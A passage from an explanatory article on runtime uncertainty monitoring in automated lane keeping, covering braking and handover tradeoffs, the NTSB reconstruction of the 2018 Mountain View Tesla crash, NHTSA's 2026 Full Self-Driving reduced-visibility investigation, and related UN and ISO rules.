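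All three used the same networks and the same correction, but some may have steered the car to places where the correction was less accurate.

A car that always brakes would be safe by this definition, so Miao and colleagues also measured how much the correction delayed the car. In the scenarios that the correction made safe, the car took an average of 2.8% longer than with perfect measurements. This delay was small, but it was almost as long in clear weather, about 2.6% on average, where the car was safe without any correction.

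### The cost of caution

Average delay does not measure the risk of being hit from behind, which DeepGuard's automatic braking also carried. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s, the speed in the patch tests, suddenly brakes to a stop. A driver following at the same speed who reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of at least 30 m to avoid a collision. The simulated tests of the patch defence measured how far the car moved sideways, so they would not have detected this risk.

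A gradual response, like changing speed in steps as the race car does, reduces this risk but may come too late. The road patch can move a car out of its lane in a second, and a response that works well in slowly thickening fog would hardly have begun by then.

Handing control to the driver takes time too. The CARLA obstacle test relied on an operator to take over but did not measure how quickly a person can respond. A car that points 2° off course at 20 m/s drifts sideways by 0.7 m per second. With 0.8 m to spare on each side, it reaches the lane line in just over a second. A driver who is looking elsewhere has to notice the warning, work out what is wrong and correct the steering in that time. The system therefore has to keep steering until the driver takes over, even though it has just flagged its own steering as unreliable. Frequent false alarms could delay the driver's response further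 if drivers learn to ignore them.

Stopping isn't reliably safe either when the lane's position is unknown, because the car has to follow the lane while it stops. A car braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes five seconds and 50 m to stop. If it goes straight for those 50 m on a bend with a radius of 200 m, it ends up about 6 m from its original path. Braking twice as hard reduces this to about 1.6 m, which is still enough to leave the lane.

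The formula used by Miao and colleagues gives no result if the car cannot stay safe from any of its plausible positions. When all the ground is uncertain, SUPER-AD's scores approach 0.5 for every path, so they no longer distinguish between the paths.

A car can avoid some of these situations by always driving slowly enough to stop within the road it has already identified. If it brakes at 4 m/s², its top speed is about 18 m/s when it can identify 40 m of lane and about 9 m/s when it can identify 10 m. Trisovic and colleagues build a similar rule into their controller, which can't plan beyond the part of the road that the camera has seen and favours a low speed at the end of each plan. The rule works when visibility shrinks gradually, but it doesn't protect against a confident detection of the wrong lane.

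If the lane disappears suddenly, the car can follow the last path it trusted while it brakes. OpenPilot plans about 100 m ahead, which is more than enough to stop from 20 m/s. But the car would have to save that path before the images became misleading and track its own movement accurately while following it. It would also end up stopped in a traffic lane.

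## Tesla's lane keeping on public roads: the Mountain View crash and the reduced-visibility investigation

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X steered itself out of its lane on a California highway and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, began to investigate whether a newer Tesla system detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras' view. The two cases provide some of the best public evidence on lane keeping in production cars, but neither shows how confident the software was before a crash.

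### The last ten seconds at Mountain View

The car was travelling south on US Highway 101 in the second lane from the left. The leftmost lane was about to become an exit. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, had been on for 19 minutes. Its Autosteer function steered the car using a forward camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors, while its cruise control kept a set distance from the car ahead.

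The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reports that a broken white line separated the exit lane from the Tesla's lane and became solid 287 m before the barrier. At 192 m, it split into two solid lines with a gore between them, a triangle of bare pavement that cars are not supposed to enter. The gore was 5.3 m wide at the barrier. Its right-hand line, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane, was worn and faded along the first half. The left-hand line was easier to see.

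These are readings from the car's log, with distances converted to metres:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Distance to barrier | Gap to car ahead | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 65.7 mph | 286 m | 25.5 m | 1.3° left |
| 6.9 | 64.2 mph | 199 m | 25.5 m | 1.6° left |
| 5.9 | 64.1 mph | 171 m | 25.0 m | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 | 63.1 mph | 142 m | 24.5 m | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 | 61.9 mph | 114 m | none detected | 0.3° right |
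| 2.9 | 62.4 mph | 86 m | none detected | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 | 65.3 mph | 58 m | none detected | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 | 68.4 mph | 28 m | none detected | 3.8° left |
| 0 | 70.8 mph | 0 m | | |

Autosteer turned left about 21 m past the point where the line split. If the gore widened evenly, its two lines were about 0.6 m apart when the car turned. Two seconds later the car was centred between them, where they would have been about 2.2 m apart, slightly more than the car's width.

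The car ahead stayed in the original lane. With no car to follow, the cruise control accelerated the Tesla towards 75 mph, the speed the driver had set on a road with a 65 mph limit. The increase from 61.9 to 70.8 mph raised the car's kinetic energy by 31% before it hit the barrier.

Autopilot did not warn the driver that the car was leaving its lane, the collision warning did not sound, and the automatic emergency brakes did not engage. The driver neither braked nor steered, although he had time to do both. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 27.7 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road, would have stopped it in 48 m, so a driver who looked up at that moment would have had more than two seconds to start braking and still stop in time.

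The published readings are one second apart, and the car covered nearly 30 m between them, so they don't show exactly when the turn began or the farthest the wheel moved.

### Why Autosteer turned left

The NTSB concluded that Autosteer steered into the gore because of limitations in the software that processes the camera images, but could not determine the exact reason. Tesla's engineers suggested that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane lines, had picked up a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The sun was also shining towards the camera, 6° left of straight ahead and about 26° above the horizon. Investigators who drove the route four days later at about the same time of day noticed only minor glare and could see the lines, but could not establish how the sun had affected the camera.

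Whether a runtime monitor could have raised an alarm may depend on which of the engineers' two suggestions is right. If Autosteer lost the lane lines, its confidence in them may have dropped, and an alarm with a suitable threshold could have sounded. If it took the brighter line for the edge of its lane, its confidence may have stayed high, as in the invented ensemble whose five networks all followed an old lane line and agreed on the wrong angle.

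The published log data cover speed, steering angle, sideways acceleration and the distance to the car ahead, but not the lane lines that the software detected or any confidence in them. The lack of a warning doesn't show how confident the software was either. Its confidence may have been high, it may have been low but not low enough to trigger an alarm, or the software may not have calculated a confidence that could trigger one. Autosteer did have a message for the driver when it lacked adequate data from its camera or sensors, so it had at least a basic check on its inputs.

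Autosteer used both the lane markings and the car ahead to decide where to steer, and at the split it went one way while the car ahead went the other. A monitor could have treated this disagreement as another sign of trouble, without relying on confidence. But it would also have raised an alarm whenever the car ahead changed lanes, unless it had some way to tell the two situations apart.

The car had probably made the same error before. The driver's family and a friend said Autopilot had steered towards this gore many times. Four days before the crash, the driver texted the friend that Autopilot had nearly made him hit the median again. The NTSB checked 15 days of the car's morning commutes and found two similar turns to the left, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times the driver had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds. The log had no GPS positions, so investigators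 inferred the location from his usual route and timing.

If Autosteer was on at this spot on all 15 mornings, it failed there on roughly one morning in seven or eight. A failure rate averaged over all highway miles would not reveal such a place, because a commuter may drive hundreds of miles between swerves. A long drive without a failure is also weak evidence of how Autosteer would handle a junction that was not on the route.

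The NTSB blames "processing software" and does not identify a particular network. The crash is therefore evidence about the lane-keeping system as a whole and can't be attributed to convolution or any other part of the design.

### The driver and the warnings about his hands

The driver was most likely distracted by a game on his phone. Phone logs showed that the game was the frontmost app at the time of the crash, and the phone's data use over the last 11.5 minutes was typical of online play. The logs could not show whether he was holding the phone. The NTSB treats his inattention as a separate part of the probable cause, along with his overreliance on Autopilot.

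Autopilot's warnings earlier in the drive were about the driver's hands, not the lane. Autosteer checked for light turning force on the steering wheel. In the 19 minutes before the crash, it gave two visual alerts because it detected no force, one of which was followed by a sound. Over the whole trip, it detected no force for about a third of the time Autopilot was on.

These alerts came too slowly to be of much use against a sudden steering error. On a divided highway, behind another car and above 45 mph, the first visual alert came only after three minutes without detected force on the steering wheel. At 64 mph, the car travels 3.2 miles in that time. A sound followed 15 seconds later, and another 10 seconds after that. If the driver still didn't respond within 5 seconds, the car slowed to a stop. According to its log, the Mountain View car had gone only six seconds without detecting force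 on the wheel when it crashed.

The NTSB found that steering-wheel force is a poor measure of a driver's attention, and that the system's ineffective monitoring contributed to the crash. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, or watch the road carefully without applying enough force for the sensor to detect.

In June 2018 Tesla released software that made the alerts respond to road conditions. It warned immediately if the driver's hands were off the wheel and it detected unusual lane lines, or if it found no valid lane and had no car ahead to follow. Nobody knows whether this would have prevented the crash. The missing-lane alert might have come late, since the Tesla was still following another car when it turned. The alert for unusual lines would have helped only if the software had recognised the lines at the crash site as unusual.

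### The barrier

The barrier affected the severity of the crash but did not cause the car to leave its lane. The end of the concrete was normally protected by a crash cushion, which collapses on impact to slow a car gradually. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota Prius had crushed the cushion at more than 75 mph, and its driver had survived.

The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage to the state's transport department, despite rules requiring it to do so. Maintenance workers discovered the damage on 20 March but had no date for a replacement. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

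Cars had hit the cushion at least five times in the three years before the Tesla crash, and another car hit it two months later. Human drivers evidently had trouble at this split too. A system that copied their steering would not have learned from those crashes unless its training data included the correct path through the split.

Tesla had designed the collision warning and emergency brakes to recognise vehicles, and NHTSA's tests at the time used only vehicles as targets, at speeds up to 45 mph. Neither system was designed to detect the end of a barrier, so the car had no second system that could catch the steering error.

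### Tesla's account of Mountain View

Tesla held that drivers had to supervise Autosteer at all times. Before first using it, they had to accept a notice that it was unsuitable for roads whose lane markings are "absent, faded, or ambiguous". The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot's features. The driver in the Mountain View crash also knew from experience that the car had trouble at this split.

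This position requires drivers to judge which markings will be ambiguous to the camera. At Mountain View, investigators could easily see the lines that Autosteer failed to follow. A driver new to the road would have had little reason to switch the system off, and the car allowed Autopilot on any road where it could detect lane markings. After an earlier crash, the NTSB had already asked Tesla to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for, and the agency classed Tesla's response as unacceptable.

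Investigators also asked whether stripes painted inside the gore would have kept the car out of it. Tesla replied that stripes would have made no difference with the software installed at the time, but might help newer versions. In the nine days before the crash, Tesla had tried 13 times to send the car a newer version of its vision software, but the connection was poor and every attempt failed. The update was meant to improve general performance, and there is no evidence that it would have corrected this error.

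Tesla initially took part in the investigation as a formal party. The NTSB removed the company in April 2018 for breaking the terms of that arrangement, although Tesla's lawyers continued to answer technical questions. Tesla later reported that its revised software was better at identifying lanes and at predicting them on hilly and curving roads.

### Does Full Self-Driving detect that it can't see?

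NHTSA's investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also handles city streets. It requires driver supervision despite its name. FSD relies only on cameras because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. At the same time, Tesla introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

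NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns this monitor and describes the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had counted nine, which killed one person and injured another. Electrek reports that the death occurred in November 2023, when a Tesla hit a pedestrian.

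In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency's summary doesn't describe any crash as a lane departure, so it is evidence about the warning system more than about lane keeping. But both use the same cameras, and glare that hides a vehicle can also hide a lane line.

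Tesla started work on an improved degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak result, though "affected" could mean anything from an earlier alert to no crash. Nine crashes are also too few for a reliable estimate, because even if they were a random sample of all such crashes, three out of nine would be consistent with a true share from 7% to 70%.

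NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes, because the company told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. A monitor that fails to recognise poor visibility could add to the problem. If engineers search the records for crashes in which the monitor detected degraded vision, they will miss those in which it failed to detect it.

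### The figures NHTSA requested

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the first stage. This figure counts all vehicles under investigation, whether or not they have been shown to have a defect.

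On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert and the times between a loss of visibility, its detection and the warning. For two versions of the detector, it also asked for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, and for the number of training and test examples that showed fog, glare or dust.

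An engineer could use such counts to calculate the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold Tesla uses. NHTSA would need the individual confidence values, not just the counts, to check whether the detector is calibrated. The letter asks for all tests related to the alleged defect but doesn't name a calibration test.

NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla changed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and what tradeoffs it made. In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 18 of 20 dangerous episodes of glare and slows the car needlessly 50 times a month. Raising its threshold might cut the needless slowdowns to 10 but also reduce the episodes caught to 12. Drivers would notice the smoother ride immediately, but most would never experience one of the six additional misses.

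A correct detection is useful only if the driver notices the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested how they affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

The letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla says FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replies to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe these statements may be less likely to take over when visibility is poor, which makes a reliable warning more important.

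### Tesla's replies and the status of the case

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon counting", a way of processing the camera signal that it said eliminated the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released this or which cars had it. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the test results behind the claim. It also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limitations of a system that uses only cameras.

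Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Bloomberg News when the agency upgraded the case, according to Transport Topics. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, but no public version appears to have been released. In mid-October, the engineering analysis was apparently still open, with no report of a recall for this alleged defect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) mentions a recall of about 2.03 million Teslas nearly three years earlier, which preceded the visibility investigation.

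Tesla's broader defence is its crash rate. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of one major collision every 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD engaged and one every 2.1 million miles when people drive Teslas manually with safety features such as emergency braking on. Tesla also compares FSD with a US average of about one every 699,000 miles, but critics object that this average mixes different kinds of driving and different definitions of a crash.

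Even the comparison between Teslas can't show how well FSD detects its own limits. Drivers choose where to use it and take over when it makes mistakes, so the figure measures the system and the driver together. The figure also averages over all conditions. If one mile in a thousand has blinding glare and the risk of a crash is 20 times higher on those miles, the overall crash rate rises by only about 2%.

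Individual crashes are hard to learn from while the data remain private. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports a fatal crash on Route 55 that appears more similar to the Mountain View crash than the reduced-visibility cases are. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was engaged, but the public version is redacted. It is not known whether the system steered the car across the median or gave a warning.

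### What the rules require

The United States has no performance standards for partial automation or driver monitoring systems, and no requirement to record how a car's automation was operating, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The gap affects other manufacturers too. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists missing rules on data recording and deficiencies in Ford's system among the issues in a fatal 2024 crash in Philadelphia. NHTSA can investigate a defect and seek a recall, but the NTSB's Mountain View report criticised this approach because it "essentially relies on waiting for problems to occur".

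Many other countries apply vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations, and two of these cover lane keeping. UN Regulation 157 applies to automated systems that let the driver stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over. Such a system must detect when it has to hand back control. It must also detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and compensate for them, for example by slowing down. The regulation's original version, for speeds up to 60 km/h, required a forward detection range of at least 46 m. But a range measured in good conditions doesn't show whether the system will detect that fog has reduced it.

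UN Regulation 171 covers systems that the driver must supervise, such as FSD (Supervised). Manufacturers must describe the conditions in which the system is designed to work, and the system must inform the driver when it detects that it has reached a limit of those conditions. This requirement does not cover limits that the system fails to detect, which is the failure alleged in the NHTSA case.

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover the design process and are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 21448 concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera misreading a faded line. Engineers following it must look for conditions that trigger such errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to machine learning, including the choice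 of training data and monitoring after release.

None of the four appears to require calibrated uncertainty or set a numerical test for it, such as a maximum expected calibration error. For the failures NHTSA is investigating, a calibration test would be less useful than a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate at specified levels of glare, fog and dust, because good calibration doesn't ensure that a monitor raises alarms. The agency has asked Tesla for the counts needed to calculate these rates but has not said what rates would be acceptable.
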